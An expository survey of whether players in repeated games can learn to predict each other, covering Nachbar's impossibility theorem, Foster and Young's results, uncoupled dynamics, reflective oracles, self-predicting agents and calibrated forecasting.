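| Player plays Y | 9, 10 | 1, 1 |

In a game where the best response to X is Y and the best response to Y is X, two copies of the same non-randomizing strategy always choose the same action, so neither ever plays a best response to the other. An impatient player who could learn to predict a copy of itself would therefore abandon any such strategy. But every belief has a best response that doesn't randomize. A player using that best response must hold a belief that would not let it learn to predict a copy of itself.

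### Does learning have to fail?

Nachbar's theorem shows that caution alone can't guarantee that learning succeeds, but he doesn't claim that learning must fail, or even that failure is likely. Estimating how often it fails would require assigning probabilities to players' initial beliefs, which he avoids because that would itself build in some coordination.

Nachbar's survey *Belief Learning* adds that the theorem limits which models of learning one can construct, and that players can sometimes reach equilibrium without satisfying its conditions. In fictitious play, an early model of learning, each player assumes that the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and estimates that bias from past moves. The assumption is false, since each player responds to what the other has done. In Matching Pennies, the frequencies of the four pairs of moves still approach a quarter each, although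 the sequence usually contains patterns that real coin tosses would not.

The outcome can be much worse in a coordination game. Suppose A and B each get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and forecast each other using Laplace's rule. When a forecast is exactly 1/2, A plays heads and B plays tails, so they fail to match in round 1. In round 2, A gives B a 1/3 probability of playing heads and plays tails, while B gives A a 2/3 probability and plays heads. Both forecasts then return to 1/2, and the cycle begins again. Each player correctly learns that the other plays heads half the time, but they never match. The players can't detect the alternation, which an observer would notice within a few rounds, because Laplace's rule counts past heads and tails but ignores their order.

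### Evil twins

A stronger version of the theorem appeared in 2005. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), an earlier text of that paper, describes three conditions that no beliefs can satisfy together in a large class of games. The first two, learnability and consistency, are close to Conventional Prediction and Conventional Optimization. The third requires the set of strategies to be diverse and is weaker than neutrality for most purposes. Even a set containing only "always heads" and "always tails" meets it.

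Nachbar calls *s′* an "evil twin" of *s* if a player using *s* against *s′* would eventually learn that *s* was a mistake, provided the player's forecasts became accurate. In Matching Pennies, the evil twin plays the action that beats the one *s* chooses. In a game where both players want their actions to differ, the evil twin of *s* is *s* itself. Diversity ensures that the set contains an evil twin for each of its strategies, which makes learnability and consistency incompatible.

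The 1997 paper left largely open whether players could escape by both randomizing and settling for nearly optimal play. The later version settles this question. It also requires less accurate prediction, since forecasts may be wrong in some rounds as long as the share of such rounds shrinks to zero.

Giving one player more computing power doesn't remove the conflict either. Nachbar considers a case in which one player's set contains the finite automata and the other's contains all computable strategies. This case violates his diversity condition because it treats the players differently, but learnability and consistency are still incompatible.

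The Prisoner's Dilemma is an exception to the theorem because defection is dominant. For an impatient player, always defecting is a best response to any belief, and it is simple enough to belong to any reasonable set of strategies. For other games, Nachbar would rather keep learnability and consistency and give up diversity. He suggests that a prudent player might consider payoffs when deciding what its counterpart could do, but he leaves such a theory to future work.

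### Learning only what optimal players do

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar requires players to learn too much. For learning to end in equilibrium, players need to predict only the path that results when both respond optimally to their beliefs, not every path that some pair of strategies in the set could produce.

In Norman's main example, both players get 2 if player 1 chooses heads and player 2 chooses tails. Both get 1 if player 1 chooses tails and player 2 chooses heads, and 0 if they choose the same action. If player 1 always plays heads, its evil twin always plays heads too, and both get 0. The twin could have had 2 by playing tails, so it harms itself as much as player 1. Two players who optimized and learned to predict each other would never stay on this path, so Norman doesn't require them to be able to learn it. Under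 this weaker requirement, the twin is a problem only if it is an "evil genius", whose own strategy is optimal.

Matching Pennies has evil geniuses, because a mismatcher does as well as possible by beating the matcher every round. Norman identifies the games with this problem by comparing two payoffs. One is what a player can get by committing to a definite action, if the counterpart picks whichever of its own best responses is worst for the player. The other is the lowest average payoff a counterpart can force on a player who knows the odds of each of the counterpart's actions and responds optimally.

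| Game | Payoff from committing | Lowest average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | −1 | 0 |
| Norman's example | 2 | 2/3 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2 | 2/3 |

Norman's version of the impossibility result applies when the players are impatient and committing gives each of them less than this lowest average, as in Matching Pennies and rock-paper-scissors. In Nachbar's larger class, the conflict also remains no matter how patient the players are if every near-optimal pair of strategies randomizes over all actions in every round. Norman's class generally excludes coordination games, so players can learn in some of the games where Nachbar found a conflict.

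Norman proves that his weaker kind of learning, combined with near-optimal play, brings players close to an equilibrium. One of his examples is a coordination game in which both players know that strategies remember at most a certain number of rounds, and each starts with a uniform belief over those strategies. If the limit is high enough, there are near-optimal strategies that eventually follow a simple rule: randomize until the two actions match, then repeat that action forever. With two actions and fair coins, the chance of no match in ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. A player's strategy would not be optimal on paths where the players never match, but those paths have probability zero.

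This result requires the players to know a limit on memory. If they knew only that memory was finite, strategies that had seemed alike so far could differ without limit in the future. Norman's proof also shows only that suitable strategies exist. Other strategies may be nearly optimal given the same beliefs, so the players would still need a reason to choose the ones that lead to a match. His reply shows that successful learning is possible in these games, but not that caution and optimization are enough to bring it about.

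Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies Norman's approach to language models. Kang argues that these models don't reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and instead studies agents that randomly pick one strategy the other player might be using, with probabilities set by their current beliefs, and respond optimally to it. Kang proves that these agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In simulations of five repeated games, copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, behaved as the theory predicted when they followed this procedure.

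Kang's proof excludes the games that Norman's weaker requirement doesn't work for, and it assumes that each agent's belief has a grain of truth. It therefore shows what happens once agents have suitable beliefs, but not how independently built agents would acquire them.

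## Does prediction fail when players do not know each other's payoffs?

Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule out learning when players' initial beliefs happen to suit the game. But such beliefs are hard to choose without knowing the other player's payoffs. The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young proved that in some games, rational players who don't know each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other, whatever their initial beliefs and however they learn.

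### Matching Pennies for ice cream

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) begins with Matching Pennies played for a dollar, where player A wants to match and player B wants to mismatch. If both players care only about the money, they know that the only equilibrium is for each to toss a fair coin, so each can predict the other's probabilities. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with other prizes.

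| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A plays tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

A and B play once a day and their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize or minds paying for it. Suppose for now that both are myopic, meaning they care only about the current day's result. Over the first ten days, B alternates, starting with tails, while A plays heads six times and tails four times in no obvious order.

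A might predict that B will continue the pattern with tails on day 11 and play tails to match. But if B predicts well too, B expects this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. Any other pair of definite choices in Matching Pennies has the same problem. For both forecasts to be accurate, at least one player has to randomize.

A rational player randomizes only if both actions look equally good. Suppose the history leads B to forecast that A will play heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if

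0.127 × (buy cone) + 0.873 × (eat chips) = 0.127 × (drink coke) + 0.873 × (buy shake),

where each bracket stands for the value B puts on that outcome. For this to hold, the difference in value between drinking a coke and buying a cone must be exactly 873/127, or about 6.87, times the difference between eating chips and buying a shake. If B's values come from a continuous distribution, the probability of hitting this ratio exactly is zero.

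A different forecast would require a different ratio, but B doesn't have enough forecasts to cover all the possible ratios. B's forecast depends only on its initial beliefs and the history. There are 4¹⁰ possible histories of ten days, so B has at most about a million possible forecasts for day 11. The possible forecasts for all days can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each has probability zero of making B indifferent, so the probability that any of them does is also zero. The same is true of A, so neither player ever randomizes and at least one forecast is bad every day.

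This argument would fail if B's forecast could depend on B's own tastes, because B could then always forecast the one probability that makes it indifferent between its actions. Foster and Young rule this out because A doesn't know B's tastes and can't act on them, so B can't learn anything about A from its own tastes that it couldn't learn from the history.

The indifference argument comes from James Jordan, who used it in 1993 to show that myopic players effectively can't learn a mixed equilibrium. Foster and Young point out that, by the same argument, at least one of the players can't learn to predict the other.

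### The theorem

Foster and Young measure failure by comparing each forecast with the probabilities the other player intends to use, then averaging the squared error over all rounds so far. A player learns to predict if this mean squared error goes to zero, which allows bad forecasts as long as they become rare. For example, a player who is off by 1/2 only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a mean squared error of about 0.003 after 1,024 rounds.

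Myopic players predict much less accurately when the prizes have nearly equal value. In each round, the loser must have assigned a probability of at least about 1/2 to an action the winner was certain not to take. The two players' mean squared errors therefore sum to at least about 1/4, so the errors can't both go to zero.

The theorem covers players who look ahead, and it applies under these conditions:

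- The original game is a finite, two-player, zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, as in Matching Pennies.
- Before play begins, chance adds a small independent amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous distribution on an interval of width λ. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs.
- The players repeat this game forever. They optimize exactly, have any discount factors below one, and forecast each other only from the moves they observe.

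If λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of payoffs, at least one player is certain never to learn to predict, and play is certain not to come close to a Nash equilibrium. How small λ must be depends on the discount factors. For any finite game, if the added amounts are normally distributed, failure has only a positive probability, because these amounts can turn any game into one of the troublesome kind.

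Prediction fails here because the players lack information. Any finite history leaves infinitely many possibilities for the other player's payoffs. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because the players' forecasts can already be any function of the history, including one that no program can compute, so this is not a computability result.

Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, notes that the theorem can fail if the payoffs come from a finite or countable set, since players can then tailor their forecasts to the possible payoffs. Suppose the payoffs have a one in a thousand chance of being exactly those of ordinary Matching Pennies. If they are, players who learn to predict end up tossing fair coins. The theorem's conditions also don't hold for the reflective oracles in Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth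 Problem*, because the games there are computable, and there are only countably many computable games.

### Why looking ahead does not help

Foster and Young show that in a nearly zero-sum game, even forward-looking players must randomize for many rounds in a row if both are to forecast well. The players could make every move predictable by taking turns winning, with each threatening to punish the other for breaking the pattern, but this can't last. Each player can expect about 0 or better by tossing a fair coin every round, and the two players' payoffs nearly cancel out, so if both forecast well for long enough, neither can expect much more than 0. But a player who could predict the other's next move could win that round and toss coins afterwards, which would earn more than this when λ is small, so neither player's next move can be predictable.

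The other difficulty is that indifference no longer reduces to a simple equation like B's, because today's action also affects how the counterpart plays later. Foster and Young compare playing one action for m rounds with playing the other for m rounds, each followed by the best possible continuation. If m is large, discounting makes the continuation matter little. Raising the first action's payoffs then always makes it more attractive, so the two plans can be equally good at only one level of those payoffs. The probability of drawing exactly that level is again zero.

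### Definite moves that look random

An outside observer may not notice the players' failure. Foster and Young note that average play may still approach an equilibrium, as it does in fictitious play, even though neither player is using an equilibrium strategy.

The theorem's standard of prediction is also open to question. Suppose A's payoffs lead it to play heads for certain, but given what B knows, heads and tails were equally likely. B's best forecast is a probability of one half for heads, yet the theorem counts this as an error of one half. *Belief Learning* describes another standard, which compares B's forecast with the probability someone would assign if they knew how A's behaviour depends on its payoffs but not what those payoffs were. By this standard, both players can predict each other correctly.

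When myopic players play a game close to Matching Pennies, B can keep learning about A's payoffs indefinitely without ever learning enough to know A's next move. Each move rules out roughly half of the payoffs that A might have, but the next move depends on a finer detail of them. Foster and Young's theorem therefore shows that B can't discover what A is about to do, but B's forecasts can still be as good as its information allows.

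### Players who only nearly optimize

The proof requires players to act on even the smallest difference in payoff. Young thinks there is little evidence that people optimize this exactly, and considers it more realistic to assume that players don't know each other's payoffs. The theorem need not hold for a player who also randomizes when two actions have nearly equal payoffs.

Foster and Young showed this in 2003 with a method based on hypothesis testing, which Young summarizes:

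1. Each player picks a random hypothesis about the fixed probabilities with which the counterpart plays each action.
2. It plays a smoothed best response, which favours the better action but shifts gradually towards an even mix as the payoffs become equal.
3. From time to time, it records the counterpart's moves for a long stretch of rounds.
4. If the frequencies differ too much from its hypothesis, it picks a new one at random. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

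In Matching Pennies, suppose A hypothesizes that B plays heads 80% of the time. A then plays mostly heads, and if B actually plays heads 52% of the time, A starts again with a new guess. Eventually both players happen to guess close to 50%. Their smoothed responses are then close to 50% too, so both hypotheses tend to pass their tests.

For any finite game and any ε, suitable settings keep the players at an ε-equilibrium, where neither can gain more than ε by switching strategy, in at least a share 1 − ε of rounds. If the players make their tests stricter slowly enough, their behaviour converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria. They need no special initial beliefs, but they reach accurate forecasts by random search rather than by working out the other player's payoffs. Yang and Wu's *Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games* (2025) proves convergence to a set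 of approximate equilibria when players also try new hypotheses at random, less often when their payoffs are high.

Players can reach equilibrium without forecasting. In Foster and Young (2006), *Regret testing*, a player occasionally tries a random action and compares the results with its usual payoff. If some action did clearly better, the player picks a new mixed strategy partly at random. This keeps play near equilibrium most of the time in any finite two-player game, even if the players don't know they have an opponent. They can't tell when they have reached an equilibrium, so they may leave it, but on average they take much less time to find one than to leave it.

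Players who optimize exactly can also predict well if their beliefs are partly random. *Learning with Hazy Beliefs* (Foster and Young, 1996) proved that myopic players whose beliefs contain a small random component can predict well, respond optimally and come arbitrarily close to equilibrium. Their actions vary because their beliefs do, so they don't have to be indifferent between those actions.

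Bayesian players can succeed too. *Bayesian Learning, Smooth Approximate Optimal Behavior, and Convergence to ε‐Nash Equilibrium* (Noguchi, 2015) constructs a single pair of initial beliefs that leads players to an approximate equilibrium for any slightly perturbed two-player game and any discount factor below one. This proves that suitable beliefs exist, but not that two players would each choose their half of the pair.

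### Is ignorance of payoffs enough to cause trouble?

A related obstacle affects players who neither forecast nor optimize. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied players who continuously adjust their mixed strategies. The adjustments are "uncoupled" if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic rule of this kind always leads to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one equilibrium.

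One example is a three-player game from Jordan's work. Each player chooses X or Y. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. If each gets a payoff of 1 for succeeding, the only equilibrium is for all three to toss fair coins. But if player 3 gets 1.04 for playing X when player 1 plays Y, then in equilibrium player 1 plays X about 51% of the time.

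Suppose player 1 is at that 51% and the others are at 50%. Player 1 should stay there if player 3's payoff is 1.04, and move back to 50% if it is 1. Under an uncoupled rule, player 1's move can't depend on player 3's payoff, so it must be the same in both cases. The rule must therefore leave player 1 at 51% in both if it is to reach equilibrium in the first. The same holds for the other players, so no player corrects its own small departures from equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell show that some departures then grow.

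They conclude that a lack of information about others' payoffs is enough to cause such failures, so the failures need not come from assumptions about rationality. Hypothesis testing and regret testing are also uncoupled, but this theorem does not cover them because they search randomly. Uncoupled rules can also work in two-player zero-sum games, where each player can infer the other's payoffs from their own.

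Even where an uncoupled rule works, a player may gain by abandoning it. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper 2015) gives an example with two players, Rowena and Colin. Rowena's payoff comes first.

| | Colin plays left | Colin plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena plays up | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena plays down | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Up is always better for Rowena, so the only equilibrium is up and right, which gives her 13. In a second game, her payoffs from down are 17 and 14, so down is always better for her and the equilibrium is down and left. If Colin's rule is uncoupled and leads to equilibrium in both games, Rowena can play the first game as if it were the second. Colin then learns to play left, which raises her payoff from 13 to 15 and lowers his from 13 to 7. Schipper proves that if an uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in all games, not every player has an incentive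 to adopt it when the others use it.

### Known payoffs and an unknown partner

Knowing the payoffs doesn't guarantee success if the other player may use any strategy. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022), Loftin and Oliehoek consider a game in which Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions and score 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Alice knows the game but not Bob's strategy. Bob always forgives mistakes, meaning that if Alice commits to an action, her long-run average score doesn't depend on what she did before. They prove that for every learning algorithm Alice might use, Bob has a forgiving strategy against which she does worse than she would have by always playing the best single action.

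If Alice's algorithm eventually settles on one action, Bob can play at random until she has very probably settled. After that, he rewards only the action she was least likely to choose by playing it whenever she played it in the previous round. Alice usually never discovers this, so she matches Bob's action only about one time in N.

If Alice never stops exploring, Bob can work out how long she is likely to stay with her current action. He plays at random for that long and starts matching her only if she stays longer, which she almost never does. Loftin and Oliehoek combine these strategies to show that with ten actions, Alice's loss can be at least about 0.32 per round, and that this bound approaches 0.5 as N grows.

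This result concerns lost payoff, not forecasting errors, and Bob gives up points too if he shares Alice's goal. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest considering only partners who have a reason to adapt as they do, such as when a complicated strategy earns more than a simple one. Bob's strategy may also be uncomputable when Alice's algorithm might settle or keep exploring. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program could avoid this loss against every computable partner who forgives mistakes.

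## Can agents hold consistent beliefs about each other with help from a shared oracle?

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, and players who learn only from past moves may never learn enough to predict each other. Fallenstein and colleagues asked what agents could know about each other if they could all consult one device, which they called a reflective oracle, that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device. Nobody could build one, but with it researchers can ask whether consistent mutual beliefs exist separately from whether a program could calculate them.

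### What the oracle answers

A query gives the oracle a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, to test whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random, with any odds. The oracle makes a new random draw for each query, so two programs that make the same query may get different answers.

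This freedom at the threshold lets the oracle handle a contrarian program. Let C ask whether C itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, C outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to always answer yes, and C would never output 1. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would have to always answer no, and C would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − x must equal 1/2. Leike and colleagues point out that every reflective oracle has to answer this query with a fair coin toss. If the threshold were 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time, and C would output 1 with probability 0.7.

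The oracle makes no mistake about C, because C's probability of outputting 1 is exactly at the threshold. Another program can estimate this probability by asking the oracle about different values of p. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it to about 0.001. This gives the program a correct but approximate probabilistic prediction.

### Why consistent answers exist

C can't refute the oracle because it sees only a yes or a no, not the probability that the oracle says yes. If the oracle says yes slightly more often, C outputs 1 slightly less often. C's output probability changes continuously with the oracle's, so forecast and outcome agree at some point, as they did for the published election forecast. A program that repeats its query a thousand times can estimate the oracle's probability well and react more sharply, but its reaction is still continuous.

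No program can calculate a reflective oracle's odds. Leike and colleagues use an argument like this one. Suppose C could calculate x to within 1/3, and output 0 if its estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. C would involve no chance, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, making x either 0 or 1. An error of 1/3 is too small to confuse the two, so C would always do the opposite of the oracle's answer, and the oracle would be wrong. Leike and colleagues also prove that no program can rely on reflective oracles to solve the halting problem.

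The general existence proof has to cover infinitely many programs that may all query the oracle about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a table that lists the oracle's probability of answering yes to each query and each program's probability of outputting 1. They then define a correction for any such table. A program's new probability comes from the table's entries for the states it could be in one step later. The oracle's new probability of answering yes is 1 if the program's listed probability is above the query's threshold, 0 if it is below, and any value from 0 to 1 if the two are equal.

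A table describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own permitted corrections. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions in 1952, guarantees that such a table exists. One condition of the theorem is that any blend of two permitted corrections is also permitted. An oracle that had to answer yes or no with certainty would violate this condition at the threshold.

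### Choosing an action with one query

An agent can use the oracle to find a best response. Suppose its actions are heads and tails and its payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that simulates the game, including the counterpart's program, and outputs 1 with probability ½(1 + u(heads) − u(tails)), where u is the payoff from each action in that simulation. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then plays heads if the answer is yes and tails otherwise. The oracle must answer yes if heads has the higher expected payoff and no if tails does. The counterpart can choose the same way. The agents don't end up endlessly simulating each other, because each one only makes a single query, which the oracle answers without running any program.

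In Matching Pennies, count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let the mismatcher play heads with probability q. The matcher's E outputs 1 with probability q, so the matcher always plays heads if q is above 1/2 and always plays tails if q is below it. The mismatcher responds in the opposite way to the matcher's probability of heads. The oracle's answers are therefore consistent only if both players play heads with probability 1/2, and they get this randomness from the oracle.

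Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium. They present this as a foundation for game theory, since each agent treats its counterpart as an ordinary part of the environment and needs no separate list of players. The approach also gives players a reason to keep to their mixed strategies. A player could ignore a random answer and always play heads without immediately doing worse, but it would then be running a different program, and a counterpart that asked the oracle about that program would beat it every time.

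### Beliefs that cover every program

These agents know each other's programs. Leike and colleagues considered players who don't and who need beliefs with a grain of truth. They looked for a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

Small sets of this kind were already known. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such set consists of the strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the counterpart defects, and defect from then on. A player who believes its counterpart uses one of these strategies has a best response among them. But the set loses this property if it also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the counterpart's last move.

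Leike and colleagues' solution uses every strategy that a program can carry out with coin tosses and access to one fixed reflective oracle, including all computable strategies. The oracle removes two obstacles that ordinary programs cannot overcome.

No program can list all the computable strategies without including programs that sometimes fail to halt. Suppose that after some history, a program plays heads with probability 0.5, plays tails with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may assign heads any probability from 0.5 to 0.8, with the rest going to tails. Every program then counts as a strategy, so a player can list them all and give each a positive probability. A program with the oracle can calculate the resulting forecasts.

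The other obstacle, which Prasad found in one-shot games, is that a program can't always tell whether two actions are exactly tied. A query about E avoids this problem because the oracle picks the better action if there is one and either one if they are tied. The best response therefore also belongs to the set.

### What the later paper corrected

Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor returned to the problem with Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The 2016 paper had stated that convergence to equilibrium in a known repeated game followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the paper neither constructed the set of strategies this requires nor proved that the theorem's conditions hold, and they do both. The earlier paper also required players to know that the others are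 Bayesian, meaning that they update by the rules of probability and respond optimally. The new paper removes this condition, which the theorem never needed.

According to the corrected result, Bayesian players with beliefs of this kind eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, sufficiently impatient players eventually choose heads or tails with nearly equal probability, although an optimal player never has to randomize.

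The 2016 paper's main theorem covers players who don't know the game, for whom a grain of truth is not enough to correct mistaken beliefs. Leike and colleagues describe a matcher who repeats heads, heads, tails while the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but each may start out nearly certain that any change would bring a payoff of zero forever. Given that belief, keeping the same strategy is optimal, so the players never find out that they are wrong.

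Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, gets players out of such traps. A player draws one hypothesis about its whole environment at random, acts on it for a while, and then draws again, much as Kang's language-model agents do with strategies. The random draws lead players to try actions that a Bayesian player might avoid forever. If all the players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1 in every computable game, even if they don't know at first that other players exist.

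### How this escapes the impossibility results

Nachbar's theorem requires every randomizing strategy in the set to have a non-randomizing stand-in that picks only actions the original might have picked. Wyeth and colleagues give a strategy that breaks this condition. They number all the programs that can use the oracle. In round t, the strategy queries the oracle for the action program t is more likely to play, then plays the other one. Every non-randomizing strategy in the set is program n for some n. In round n, their strategy is certain to play the opposite of what program n plays, so program n can't stand in for it.

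Nachbar's proof requires such stand-ins because it relies on an opponent that computes a player's next move and exploits it. If the move depends on a random answer from the oracle, the opponent can learn only the probability of each move. Every belief has a best response that never randomizes, but Leike and colleagues note that a program with the oracle typically can't carry it out.

Foster and Young's theorem fails here for a different reason. It assumes that payoffs vary continuously, but here a program has to be able to calculate them. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle affects the players' beliefs through the probabilities it fills in for programs that never halt. It can therefore make the two actions in Matching Pennies exactly equal in value, a coincidence that Foster and Young showed to have probability zero in their setting. Their theorem still holds for payoffs that vary continuously.

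### Approximating the oracle

Although no reflective oracle is computable, Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. This means a program can print a series of estimates of each answer that converges to the right one, but it never indicates when the estimates have settled. The halting problem is limit-computable too, because a program can run another program while printing "doesn't halt", and switch to "halts" if the other one stops. The output changes at most once, but an observer who sees "doesn't halt" can't tell whether the change is still to come.

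A program can approximate the oracle by searching through tables of possible answers. A table at stage k covers the first k queries and gives the probability for each as a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The search can test a table for contradictions in finite time by running the program in each query for k steps, with the table in place of the oracle. If the table passes, the search extends it to one more query with finer probabilities. If no extension passes, the search backs up and tries another table. Because a reflective oracle exists, at least one sequence of extensions can continue forever. There are only finitely many tables at each stage, so the search returns to each stage only finitely often, and every answer eventually settles.

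One could stop the search at any time and use its current table, but there is no way to know how good that table is. Ten queries with 1,025 possible odds each already give about 10³⁰ tables to search. However long the search runs before it stops, an ordinary program can calculate the table it stops at. A contrarian program could therefore look up that table's forecast of its own action and do the opposite. Two players who have to move by a deadline can't count on their provisional tables to predict each other.

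### Why would everyone have the same oracle?

Each player's beliefs are about programs that use the same oracle as that player. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to see what could justify it.

The difficulty is that there are many reflective oracles, and different ones can lead the same players to different equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational-valued payoffs, some reflective oracle leads the players to that equilibrium. In the Battle of the Sexes, one oracle makes both players choose action a, another makes both choose b, and a third makes each player choose its favourite action two thirds of the time.

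Suppose the agent has the oracle that leads to a and the counterpart has the one that leads to b. The agent's oracle correctly predicts that a counterpart consulting the same oracle would play a, so the agent plays a. But the actual counterpart plays b, and both get 0. In a single round of Matching Pennies, separate oracles would do no harm, because the game has only one equilibrium and every reflective oracle leads to it.

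The shared oracle therefore hides a choice of equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues describe it as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs. Their construction proves that consistent beliefs exist for all programs at once, but it doesn't explain how separate agents would come to hold the same ones. The search for an oracle doesn't explain this either, because two programmers who ordered the queries differently or started with different tables could end up with different oracles.

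Nachbar argued that agents need some coordination before the first round to learn successfully, and the shared oracle provides it. This coordination is unusually powerful because a single agreement covers every computable game. Wyeth and colleagues speculate that the assumption of a shared oracle may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is least troubling for one agent that predicts its own later choices, because it doesn't need to agree with any other agent.

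### Agents that also predict themselves

Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google developed a theory of such agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025. An ordinary Bayesian player has beliefs about its environment, including the other players, and treats its own choice as separate from that environment. These agents instead have beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent as well as everything around it. An agent's own action is then evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents will do.

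Suppose such an agent plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. It believes there is a 50% chance that its counterpart runs the same program and makes the same choice. Otherwise, it expects the counterpart to be equally likely to cooperate or defect, whatever the agent does. Suppose also that the agent's choice tells it nothing about which case it is in. If it cooperates, it expects the counterpart to cooperate with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so its expected payoff is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. If it defects, that probability is 0.25, so its expected payoff is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates, as it would whenever it believed the chance of a matching program was above 3/7, or about 43%.

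This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it took that action. The agents in Fallenstein and colleagues' model follow causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects, so they would defect.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents have good reason to expect some similarity between themselves and other agents. They use a version of Solomonoff's method that gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions. For example, if an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. They prove that under this method, an agent's beliefs about itself and about its environment are always linked to some degree. Without this link, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary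 Bayesian player.

Isaac Levi objected that an agent can't predict its own choice while it is deliberating. In this theory, the agent's forecast of itself must give every action a nonzero probability, because it can't condition on an action it is certain not to take. An agent that plans fully ignores this forecast when it chooses and compares only what it expects to follow from each action.

For these agents, a grain of truth means giving positive probability to the universe that contains them. Meulemans and colleagues construct beliefs that do this and that cover every computable universe. One version uses reflective oracles, and another uses what they call a reflective universal inductor, a method of prediction that works even in universes whose inhabitants use the same method. With such beliefs, the agents' forecasts of themselves and each other converge to the truth. The inductor removes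 the need for an oracle, but it seems to raise the same question of why separate agents would share it.

The agents don't generally reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player treats the others' strategies as fixed. In what Meulemans and colleagues call an embedded equilibrium, each player considers what changing its own strategy would indicate about players who resemble it. Mutual cooperation between two copies of an agent in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium.

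In repeated games, agents who predict themselves provably converge to an approximate "subjective" embedded equilibrium. Each agent does as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to the others', and its forecasts of actual play are nearly correct. But two agents who always cooperate never see what would have happened if one had defected. One of them may cooperate only because it believes that if it defected, the other would too, when in fact the other would have cooperated anyway. Ordinary Bayesian players in repeated games still play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium despite such untested errors, but agents who predict themselves need further conditions before their play approaches an embedded equilibrium based on the true links between their choices.

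## How reliable can forecasts be against an opponent who reacts to them?

Players who share a reflective oracle can know the exact odds of each other's moves, but nobody can build such an oracle. An ordinary program that can toss coins can meet a weaker standard, calibration, even against an opponent who knows the program and wants it to fail. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. Dawid (1982) explained the idea with rain forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, and later authors have kept the example.

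| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Rain | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

The forecaster announced a 60% chance of rain on five days, and it rained on three of them, matching the forecast. It announced 20% on the other five, and it rained on two of them instead of the expected one. The calibration error is the sum of the absolute gaps, |3 − 3| + |2 − 1| = 1, or 0.1 per day. Ten days are too few to conclude that the forecaster is poorly calibrated. But if the same proportions held for a thousand days, it would have rained on 200 of the 500 days with a 20% forecast instead of about 100, which is far too many to be chance.

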